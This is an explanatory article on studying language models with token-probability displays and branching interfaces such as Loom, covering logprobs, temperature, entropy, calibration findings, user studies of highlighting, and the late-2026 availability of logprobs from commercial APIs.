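# Branching interfaces and token-probability displays as instruments for studying language models

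## What a language model outputs, and how tools to show it arose

A language model is a computer program that gives probabilities to text. It takes in a piece of writing, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol, the unit in which the model reads and writes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do the programs that complete computer code or draft letters. Their users normally see one text per request. The model's own output is a good deal larger than that, and two kinds of tool show more of it. Token-probability displays print the probabilities beside the text or colour the text by them. Branching interfaces, of which Loom is the best known, keep several continuations of the same text and let the user extend any of them. (A continuation is one text sampled from a model after a given prompt.)

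### From one token to a whole text

GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside users in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt, it returns the probability that each token comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the sampler draws again. This repeats until the sampler draws a special end marker or the text reaches a set length.

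Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe this loop and use it to explain why one prompt gives different texts on different runs. The first distribution is the same every time, but the token drawn from it can vary. Each later distribution depends on all the text before it, so a different token near the beginning changes every distribution that follows. The software company Scott Logic (2021) gives an example on its blog in which the model, after "Once upon a", gave " time" (the space is part of the token) a probability of 96.45 percent. All the other tokens share the remaining 3.55 percent, so about one run in 28 continues with a different token.

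The probability of a whole sequence follows from the steps by the chain rule of probability:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact, so a program that can read the probability of each token can calculate the probability of any text. In an invented example, the prompt "The letter was from her" is followed by " brother" with probability 0.6, " lawyer" with 0.3 and " landlord" with 0.1. A comma follows " brother" with probability 0.3 and " lawyer" with probability 0.9. The probability of " brother," is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the probability of " lawyer," is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. So " lawyer," is the more likely text, even though " brother" is the more likely first token.

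The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. Even if each of 200 tokens has a high probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole text is about 4 in 10²⁰. Programs therefore usually report the logarithm of each token's probability, called the log-probability or logprob. Logprobs add where probabilities multiply, which is the reason Scott Logic gives for using them, and the 200-token text has a logprob of −44.6. Since a probability is at most 1, a logprob is at most 0, and the most likely token has the logprob nearest to 0. In natural logarithms, 0.6 becomes −0.51, 0.3 becomes −1.20 and 0.1 becomes −2.30. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the logprob gives the probability again.

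Most programs do not sample from the distribution exactly as the model gives it. They let the user set a temperature, T, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw. The rule is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and then divide by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The top token was twice as likely as the second and is now four times as likely. At temperature 2, the original probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and programs given a setting of 0 take the top token every time. This rule can miss the most likely text because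 it chooses one token at a time without taking account of what comes after, which is why it produces " brother," in the example above.

The tutorial *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* demonstrates a setting that adds a number to a token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability. It put the question "What is the capital of France?" to GPT-3 at temperature 0 and subtracted 1 from the logit of " Paris", which multiplies that token's probability relative to every other token by about 0.37. GPT-3 still answered " Paris", with a logprob of −1.61 (20 percent), against −1.72 (18 percent) for " par". If the listed figures include the penalty, as the tutorial assumes, " Paris" had a probability of about 41 percent without it. When the tutorial subtracted 10 instead, GPT-3 answered " paris", in lower case.

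### Base models and tuned models

The model in the tutorial was a base model, trained only to predict text and not yet trained to act as an assistant. It estimates how a document containing these words would continue, which helps explain why it assigned the correct answer only 41 percent on an easy question. The tokens " France" and " The" each had a probability between 2 and 3 percent, and " The" could begin a correct answer in a full sentence. The distribution therefore mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how the writer would phrase it, and the probability of one token does not separate them.

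A tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions or please human raters. ChatGPT uses tuned models. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide for people who write and think with language models, describes how the two differ for users. A base model often responds badly to a short question or a bare instruction, and may repeat the question, add more questions or change the subject. It does better when the prompt demonstrates what the user wants, for instance with a dialogue already under way. Base models can also produce a very wide range of text, and the guide reports that its community often prefers them for that reason.

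Tuning changes a language model's next-token distribution, so a display attached to a tuned model shows the distribution after tuning and does not directly show the base model's.

### What one sample hides

A help page for software from the company Straive gives an example. GPT-4o mini, a tuned model, had to suggest four wrong answers and one correct answer to the question of what the capital of France is. It listed Berlin, Madrid, Rome, Brussels and Paris. In fourth place, the probabilities were 46 percent for Brussels, 46 percent for Lisbon, 4.3 percent for London and 2.6 percent for Amsterdam. Someone reading only the finished list could not tell that Lisbon had been about as likely as Brussels, or that the two together had 92 percent of the probability.

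Differences between runs accumulate over a whole text, and the chain rule gives the rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every step offers three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two runs draw the same token at the first step with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. They stay identical for ten tokens with probability 0.46¹⁰, about 1 in 2,400. Ten runs of one prompt make 45 pairs, so the chance that any two runs agree on even their first ten tokens is below 2 percent. Real distributions vary from step to step, and runs stay together longer where the model is nearly certain, as after "Once upon a". But a text of several hundred tokens almost always contains enough steps where several tokens are plausible to separate the runs. Ten runs therefore almost always give ten different texts, of which a chat window shows one. This calculation doesn't show how much the ten differ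 in substance rather than wording.

In a classroom exercise from Calvin University, students ask a model for a joke at temperature 0 and compare it with a neighbouring team's. By the rule above, the two jokes should be the same. The students then set the temperature to 1 and generate the joke several more times. Finally, they return to temperature 0, turn on the probability display and click on each word to see the alternatives. The exercise shows the spread of possible outputs both through repeated sampling and through the probabilities themselves.

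### How the tools arose

Branching text is older than language models. In the 1980s, Jay David Bolter, Michael Joyce and John B. Smith developed Storyspace for writers of hypertext fiction, in which readers follow links between passages and no single order is the right one. Reynolds and McDonell name it as a forerunner of their own interface. Storyspace writers had to write every branch by hand, which limited how many there could be. A language model can produce branches with very little effort, so the main limit becomes the time it takes to read them.

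Displays of token probabilities also came before GPT-3. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a tool that marks up a text with statistics from a language model, so that people without technical training can judge whether a machine wrote it. Using such a display to study the model, rather than the text, required a model worth studying and some access to its token probabilities.

OpenAI supplied both on 11 June 2020, when it opened a programming interface (an API) to models of the GPT-3 family. OpenAI (2020) described it as "text in, text out", meaning that the user sends any prompt and gets back an attempt to continue its pattern. Access began as a private beta for companies such as Algolia and Quizlet and for a limited number of researchers. OpenAI did not publish the models, explaining that it needed the revenue, that the models were too large for most people to run, and that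 it could respond more easily to misuse if it controlled access. People outside the company could therefore study GPT-3 only through what the API returned, which made the optional logprobs much more important than they would have been for a model on one's own computer.

The API came with the Playground, a web page for trying it out. Its menu of settings, which *Playground Settings* reproduces, included "Show Probabilities", with four states: off, most likely, least likely and full spectrum. The stated purposes were to help developers debug a generation and see the alternatives to a token. Another setting, "Best of", hid alternatives by generating up to 20 completions on OpenAI's servers and showing the user only one. The API itself returned only a small part of the distribution. OpenAI's current reference page, *Completions*, still lists a limit of the five most likely tokens, plus the sampled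 token if it is not among them. OpenAI later offered the same kind of data for tuned chat models, and its *Using logprobs* (2023) explains how to request it.

Most people who encountered GPT-3 in 2020 did not have access to the API, and many of them used it through a game called AI Dungeon. The player types what a character does, and the model narrates what happens. Nick Walton built the first version at a student hackathon in 2019. The second, which ran on the older model GPT-2, drew 100,000 players within a week of its release that December. In AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton's company Latitude announced a version based on GPT-3 for paying players. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) gives the price as 10 dollars a month. It also describes a player, Emily Bellavia, who wrote a novel by taking turns with the game and credited the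 Dragon model as its writer.

AI Dungeon was a poor test of GPT-3's abilities, as nickwalton00 (2020) warned on Twitter on 2 August 2020. If a player began with their own prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first reply, to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. The developers had also trained Dragon further on text adventures. They blocked certain tokens, cut replies off at chosen points and gave the model only the last thousand or so tokens of the story. Players who drew conclusions about GPT-3 from the game were therefore studying a different model under unknown settings. The warning applies to any product that sits between a user and a model, including today's chat windows.

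Another limit of the game led to Loom. According to the post that introduced the program, quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, a player of AI Dungeon could edit an action or retry a reply but could save only one version of the story. The player could copy the whole adventure and continue the copy differently, but the game didn't record where the two had split, and after a few copies the player lost track. Loom saved the versions in a tree. Its creator wrote that it was for personal use and invited anyone with an OpenAI key to test it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* instead says that Loom was originally built for Latitude. The introductory post is first-hand and two years earlier, so its account is more reliable, though the later claim may reflect how closely the first Loom was tied to the game.

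Reynolds and McDonell described Loom in a February 2021 paper, which they took to a workshop on human–AI co-creation that April. By their account, Loom grew out of using GPT-3 as an assistant for writing one story from beginning to end, and it had five beta users when they wrote. Because there were so few users, and they already liked working with GPT-3, the paper is good evidence of what the interface made possible but weak evidence of how well it would serve other writers. The paper's view of language models as generators of many possible worlds became more influential than the program. In the public repository *loom*, socketteer describes the program as an experimental writing interface and warns that it is unstable and poorly documented. The code also includes a mode for block multiverse plots, which draw possible token sequences as blocks whose height is their probability, so Loom was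 from early on a probability display as well as a branching interface.

Academic researchers came to tree displays for a different purpose. In *generAItor* (2024), Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues argue that people have hardly explored the alternative outputs that a model's search algorithm passes over, and they propose a tree that users can inspect and steer while the model produces text. They wanted to explain and adapt models, whereas Loom's first users wanted to write fiction, and some of them only gradually began using the tree to learn what a model was like.

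These tools let a user study a model by reading the probabilities or by reading many continuations. The probabilities are exact, but they cover one step at a time, and nobody can follow every path by reading them, since GPT-3's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens. A continuation can be as long as the user likes and shows what small differences at the start lead to, but it is only one random sample. An outcome with a probability of 5 percent is missing from ten continuations about 60 percent of the time.

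## Reading a token-probability display

A token-probability display shows, for each position in a text, the token that the sampler drew, its logprob and, in most programs, the logprobs of a few alternative tokens. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, gives an example for developers who use Google's Gemini models. The model has to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral". In Dong's sample output, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" has −4.8219 and "Negative" has −5.6293. Raising e to the power of each number gives probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves about 0.01 for tokens that the display does not list.

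Subtracting one logprob from another gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The logprobs of "Neutral" and "Positive" differ by 4.80, and e to the power of 4.80 is about 122, so "Neutral" is about 122 times as likely. A few conversions are worth memorizing: a logprob of −0.1 is a probability of about 0.90, −0.7 is about 0.50, −2.3 is 0.10 and −4.6 is 0.01.

A token-probability display shows the alternatives along one path only. In the invented example of the letter, if a run began with " brother", the display would give the comma a probability of 0.3 at the next position. It would list " lawyer" as an alternative to " brother", but it would not show the comma's probability of 0.9 after " lawyer". To see that, the user has to put " lawyer" into the text and send a new request.

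### What the colours stand for

Many displays turn the numbers into colours, and the same colour can stand for different quantities in different programs. In the screenshots of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post that compares two OpenAI models, a green background means a high probability. GLTR, Gehrmann and colleagues' tool for spotting machine-written text, colours tokens by rank, with green for the model's top ten, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for everything else. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.98 and the second has 0.004. If the text contains the second token, GLTR colours it green, while a display that colours by probability marks it as very unlikely. Another GLTR overlay shows this gap by comparing the token's probability with the top token's.

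The model that supplies the colours may not be the one that wrote the text. The public version of GLTR ran the older models GPT-2 and BERT over whatever the user pasted in, including text written by people. Its colours show how well GPT-2 or BERT predicts the text, not what the writer might have written instead.

Some displays colour whole words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the logprobs of a word's tokens, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1 to get the word's uncertainty. More uncertain words were shaded a darker red. The averaging can hide one uncertain token in a long word. If "uncertainty" consists of "un", "certain" and "ty", with invented probabilities of 0.1, 0.99 and 0.99, the model gives the whole word a probability of 0.098. The probability converted from the average is 0.46, so the display would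 show an uncertainty of 0.54 for a word the model had a 90 percent chance of not writing.

### Forced tokens, open choices and entropy

A high probability often reflects only spelling. If a model's vocabulary splits "Brussels" into " Bruss" and "els", then "els" has a probability close to 1 whatever the question was, because the model chose the city one token earlier. *Mysteries of mode collapse* uses the second half of a word as its example of a token that ought to be nearly certain, and closing brackets and set phrases behave similarly. So a long green passage may contain only one or two real choices. These are at positions where some alternative had a substantial probability, and the tokens in between can be read as consequences of them.

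Low probabilities are ambiguous as well. A new variable name in a computer program nearly always has one, as Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, point out, because many names would do equally well. A misspelt word may have exactly the same probability for the opposite reason: one other token was almost certain, and the sampler missed it. Entropy tells these cases apart. It measures how spread out the whole distribution is at that position:

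H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For the invented probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332, which add up to an entropy of 1.30 bits. Raising 2 to this power gives 2.45, the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict. At a forced token with a probability of 0.999, the entropy is about 0.01 bits and the number of options is about 1.01. Some programs use natural logarithms and give the entropy in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), in which case the number of options is e raised to the entropy. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives two real examples. After a cutoff that kept only the most likely tokens, up to 95 percent of the probability, the entropies were 3.97 and 4.11 nats, or roughly 53 and 61 plausible alternatives.

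One can then compare a token's own surprise, −log₂ p, with the entropy, which is the average surprise at that position. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a surprise of 5.6 bits. If the entropy is also around 5.6 bits, the token is an ordinary draw. If instead the top token had a probability of 0.97 and the entropy is only 0.2 bits, the draw is unusual, and the text after it may well go in a direction the model would rarely have taken.

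### Block multiverse plots

A block multiverse plot shows several possible continuations at once, whereas an ordinary display follows one text. It has one column for each token position, and its full height represents a probability of 1. The first column divides that height among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the second divides each of these blocks among the tokens that could follow it, and so on. A block's height is therefore the probability of its token multiplied by the probabilities of the tokens leading to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers the question "Are bugs real?" with " There" at a probability of 0.5, follows it with " is" at 0.9 and then with " no" at 0.95. The block for " no" has a height of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.43.

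Zooming in on a block stretches it to the full height, which divides the height of everything inside it by the block's own probability. After a click on " There", the same " no" has a height of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is the probability of " is no" given that the answer has begun with " There". The probabilities inside the branch again add up to 1. Readers can easily lose track of this rescaling after several clicks. Zooming into a branch with probability 0.05 and then into a branch with probability 0.1 inside it fills the screen with text that the model would produce about once in 200 runs.

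Socketteer's Loom has a button for this view called "Wavefunction". The user writes a prompt, clicks "Propagate" to draw the plot, clicks a block to zoom in (Loom calls this "renormalize"), and clicks "Propagate" again to draw further columns from there. The user can also enter a known continuation beforehand, and Loom colours its blocks black, so the user can see how much probability the model gave to what a real author wrote next.

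Block multiverse plots have to stay small because the model must compute another next-token distribution for each block whose successors are shown. With five alternatives at each step, four columns require 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 distributions. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) uses the term "sampling tree" for the set of all possible output sequences and their probabilities. A block multiverse plot shows the most probable branches near the root of that tree.

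A token-probability display can still show differences between models that aren't visible in a single text. *Mysteries of mode collapse* has plots for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, a tuned one, on a question about whether bugs are real. In the tuned model's plot, the blocks shrink much more slowly from left to right. After one line break, the tuned model had a better than even chance of continuing with another line break and the words "There is no".

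### One answer, several tokens

A display ranks tokens, and readers usually want to rank answers. Take an invented display for a yes-or-no question:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0.35 |
| "Yes" | 0.31 |
| " yes" | 0.12 |
| "Yeah" | 0.05 |

"No" ranks first, and a program running at temperature 0 would print it. But the three tokens that mean yes add up to 0.48, which is 0.13 more than "No" has. The four tokens together have 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for tokens that the display does not list. If all of those meant no ("no", "Nope", "Not"), no would lead by 0.52 to 0.48. The listed tokens are enough to tell which answer is more likely only when the lead is larger than the unlisted probability, and here 0.13 is smaller than 0.17. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) applies the same condition to multiple-choice tests, where wordings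 outside the list cannot change the model's choice as long as they hold less probability than the gap between its top two options.

The missing probability also affects the entropy. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns it to one extra token called "other" and computes the entropy as usual, which gives 2.07 bits for the table above. The true entropy must be higher. If the table lists the four most likely tokens, no unseen token can have a probability above 0.05, so there are at least four unseen tokens and the entropy is at least 2.40 bits. If 100 unseen tokens share the missing 0.17 equally, the entropy is 3.20 bits. The method therefore underestimates entropy most when the model spreads its probability most widely.

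Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the general problem in the title of their paper, *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of the same idea have to share a fixed amount of probability, so each common wording of a good answer can get less probability than the only wording of a worse one. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option. They also asked for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they respelled "USA" as "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability.

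Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral ending such as "the answer is:". In an invented example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.0004 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral ending, for a score of 400. "Puddle" has 0.001 and 0.00002, for a score of 50, so the rarer phrase scores higher. On the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier part of the ARC science exam and from 57.6 to 53.5 on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right ending for a passage. Correcting for how common a phrase is seems to remove some useful information along with the bias, so the corrected scores need the same care as the raw ones.

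Numbers cause a related problem, because a model may write them in pieces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model writes digit by digit and begins its answer with "1" at a probability of 0.40 and with "7" at 0.25. After "1" it adds "0" with probability 0.50, adds "5" with probability 0.30, and stops with probability 0.20. After "7" it stops with probability 0.90. Then the answer 10 has a probability of 0.20, 15 has 0.12, 1 has 0.08 and 7 has 0.225. Seven is the most likely answer, although "1" is the most likely first token. *Certain but not Probable?* notes that an API returns logprobs only along the sequence it selected, so a display of one run cannot show this. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) accordingly limits the method of reading off answer probabilities to questions with one-token answers, such as multiple choice.

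### What the number is a probability of

For any model, a token's probability at temperature 1 is the chance that the sampler will draw it. In a base model, it is also an estimate of how often a document with the same beginning would continue with that token. Training pushes the model towards this estimate by penalizing it whenever its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text.

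For a tuned model, it is much harder to say what the number estimates. Its developers trained it to produce responses that people like or that pass some test, so there is no collection of documents whose frequencies its probabilities should match. *Mysteries of mode collapse* questions whether the outputs of text-davinci-002 are still "probabilities" in any useful sense, after tests in which the model heavily favoured 97 as a "random" number. The post first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a tuning method that rewards responses people prefer. A later correction explains that this model was probably tuned in some other way, which would mean the effect doesn't depend on that method.

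Most people who look at a display want to know the chance that the answer is true. The displayed probability may not match that chance, so the match has to be measured. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. The usual score is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting the answers into ten bins by probability, finding the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size.

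Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this for six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran each model in its base form, in its tuned form with a plain text prompt, and in its tuned form with the chat format that users normally get. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the base models, 19 for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 22 with the chat format. Tuning improved the answers by 3.7 points on average but made the probabilities much worse. The increase in error varied widely between models. It rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 42.1 for Gemma 3 4B.

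The same researchers found that the probability a model gives to "true" depends on who seems to be speaking. They showed the models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own. A shift this large makes the probability hard to treat as a measure of knowledge.

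*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examines the shape of the distributions as well as the average error. In its tests, many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Mistral's models were an exception. The paper also explains why a good calibration score can mislead. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and gets 80 percent right, its calibration error is zero, but its probabilities don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Dong recommends accepting a classification only when its probability exceeds a threshold such as 90 percent, but nearly every answer from the kind of model Müller and colleagues describe would pass.

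Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the probability of the final token is conditional on that chain, which is also sampled. Suppose 60 percent of a model's chains conclude that the answer is B, and each of those then gives "B" a probability of 0.99. A display of one such run shows 0.99, but over many runs the model answers B about 60 percent of the time. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in the chain and then gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in the chain, kept their probabilities more spread out, and were calibrated at least about as well as base models. The difference followed the developer rather than the size of the model, which suggests that training methods cause it, but Müller and colleagues could not see those methods and offer this only as a hypothesis.

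Other recent work shows that there are several kinds of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. Measuring this requires sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model's own text is as unpredictable, by the model's own probabilities, as human text is. By this measure, tuning seems to have reduced the error in the model families tested, except in Llama 3, where the experimenters suspect a fault in the setup. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), further training on prompts that ask for draws from mathematical distributions made 12 models better at matching an intended distribution, including distributions that weren't in that training. Much of what a display shows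 for a tuned model therefore depends on training choices, and further training can change it.

### What people do with highlighted text

Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR on detecting machine-written text. They reasoned that text generators mostly draw from the top of the distribution, for example at temperature 0.7, while people quite often use words that a model ranks low. A classifier given only the shares of the four colours separated human from machine text with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given the words scored 0.63.

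Thirty-five students in a university class then judged five texts without the colours and five with them, and their accuracy rose from 54.2 to 72.3 percent. Three of every five texts were machine-made, so calling every text fake would have scored 60 percent, more than the students scored without the colours. All of them saw the colours in the second round, after a short tutorial, so practice may account for part of the gain. The method also works less well when the model that wrote the text differs from the one that supplies the colours. *DeepTrust* (2022) describes GLTR as effective on text from GPT-2 and BERT and less so on text from other models.

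A token-probability display is harder to use for finding mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution by OpenAI's Codex model and a ten-minute limit. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on every token with a probability below 0.694, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To choose those tokens, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same solutions, six per task, and highlighted what at least four of the six had edited.

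| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in time between no highlights and low-probability highlights. Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones. The code from one task shows why. Codex had used "end" as a keyword, which Python does not have, and had written the wrong function name. The low-probability highlights missed both errors and marked the correct word "def". They tended to fall where a new line of thought began, because a model has many options there even if it makes no error. However, the edit-based highlights had an advantage because they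 came from people who had already solved the same tasks, so the study is better evidence that raw probabilities don't help than that a practical alternative exists.

Villavicencio and colleagues recruited 275 people with no medical occupation for a larger test and analysed results from the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. Each participant saw eight medical questions that GPT-4o mini had already answered, four correctly and four wrongly, and could check the answers through links and a search box. One group saw the plain answers, one saw each word shaded by its uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, and one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. Both kinds of score came from prompting the model to rate itself.

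People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI in 73.0 percent of cases, compared with 67.4 percent for people who saw no uncertainty information. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent. Their own accuracy did not improve (64.8 percent against 65.7). Perhaps the shading reassured them because a tuned model gives most of its tokens a high probability, which left most of the words pale, but the study did not test that explanation. The result is evidence against the common hope that showing uncertainty makes readers more careful. The other two formats didn't raise agreement, but the diagram made people check less. They clicked on links in 31.8 percent of cases, compared with 55.7 percent with the plain answers.

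### Who can see logprobs in late 2026

Access to logprobs from the leading commercial models has shrunk. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no logprobs. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported their results with the earlier GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. With reasoning off, every model they tried returned the logprob of the sampled token. Some models also returned up to 20 alternatives per position, while others gave server errors when developers requested alternatives. The older Completions interface still returns at most five alternatives per position.

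Google has also stopped returning logprobs from its Gemini 3.X models. Dong announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that the preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 returned them until one day the service began refusing the requests. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault. The reply was that it was intended and that no 3.X model returns logprobs any longer. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though another developer had reported losing them on the 2.5 models too. *Certain but not Probable?* names DeepSeek, alongside OpenAI, as a company whose API returned logprobs in 2025.

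Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user guesses that OpenAI dropped the feature because it already had to run a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens, the markers that structure a conversation. Another plausible motive is to make the models harder to imitate, since twenty probabilities per position give a rival much more information to train its own model on than one sampled word does. Reasoning models also present a practical problem, because the probabilities in the visible answer depend on a chain of thought that the user may not see.

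A model that runs on the user's own computer has none of these restrictions, because the program computes the full distribution at every step, but what the user sees depends on the software. Hugging Face's server program TGI returns the logprob of each generated token when the request sets "details" to true, and a setting called "top_n_tokens" adds alternatives, as a user explains in *Add scores output from TGI*. TGI normally does not return the whole distribution, and logprobs for the prompt need an extra option when the server starts. Loom can work with local models through llama.cpp, a program for running open models on ordinary machines. socketteer's example is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

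When a model returns no logprobs, the only way to estimate a probability is to sample repeatedly and count the results, which is slow. If an answer has a probability of 0.3, an estimate from 100 runs will usually fall between 0.21 and 0.39.

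## Growing a tree of continuations

A text file works for ten samples of one prompt, but once the user continues some of them, and then continues the continuations, it no longer shows which text came from where. A branching interface solves this by storing the texts as a tree. In the terms of Loom's *glossary / ontology*, a node holds a segment of text, and its children are alternative continuations of that segment. Children of the same parent are siblings, the node at the top is the root, and a node with no children is a leaf. Joining the text of every node from the root to a chosen node gives a path, which reads as one ordinary text. When the user generates from a node, Loom takes the prompt from that node's path.

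### From a prompt to a tree

Suppose a user writes "The letter was from her" as the root and asks for five children. With the invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, about three will begin with " brother", one or two with " lawyer", and probably none with " landlord". The user reads the five side by side, selects one that begins with " lawyer" and generates five more from there. The new texts all continue the story with the lawyer. If none of them is interesting, the user goes back to the root and extends one of its other four children.

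socketteer's Loom has a key for each of these steps and for several ways of rearranging the tree:

| Operation | Key | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | g | Adds children to the selected node |
| Move | Arrow keys | Goes to a parent, child or sibling |
| Save an edit as a new sibling | Alt-e | Keeps the old text and puts the edited text beside it |
| Split | Control-Alt-click | Divides a node into a parent and a child |
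| Merge with parent | Shift-Left | Joins two segments into one node |
| Change parent | Shift-P | Attaches a node somewhere else in the tree |

Splitting is useful because continuations rarely go wrong at the first word. If a text is good for forty words and then turns dull, the user can branch from that point. Loom divides the node there, so that the good part becomes a parent, and the dull ending and the new continuations become its children. The split should come before a space, because in most models' vocabularies the space belongs to the following token. A prompt that ends in a bare space rules out the tokens the model would normally use next, and the continuations often get worse.

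socketteer also lists keys that connect the tree to the probability display. The user selects a token with Alt-click, steps through the alternatives the model considered there, which Loom calls counterfactual tokens, and applies one of them. This is the quickest way to find out what follows an unlikely opening. As with zooming in on a block multiverse plot, though, text found this way may be very rare in ordinary sampling.

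Editing a node does not update its children. If a user changes "lawyer" to "doctor", the existing children still continue the old text and may discuss a lawsuit. The path through the edited node therefore doesn't show how the model would continue the new text. Moving a node to a new parent causes the same problem. This may not matter to a novelist, but anyone using the tree to study a model should save the edit as a sibling and generate new children from it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes the normal procedure as editing or inserting text in an earlier prompt and then regenerating the nodes that depend on it.

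### The reading view and the tree view

Loom shows a tree in two ways. The read view displays one path as continuous text, without the alternatives. The visualize view draws the nodes as a branching map. Reynolds and McDonell found that users understood the map more easily than the read view when they wanted to rearrange the tree, but the read view is better for judging the quality of a text. Users can collapse part of the map or "hoist" a node, which shows only that node and its descendants, with the node as the root. Trees still become too large to navigate by following connections, so Reynolds and McDonell added text search, named bookmarks, tags and chapters. A chapter consists of a node and everything below it, except any part that has its own chapter.

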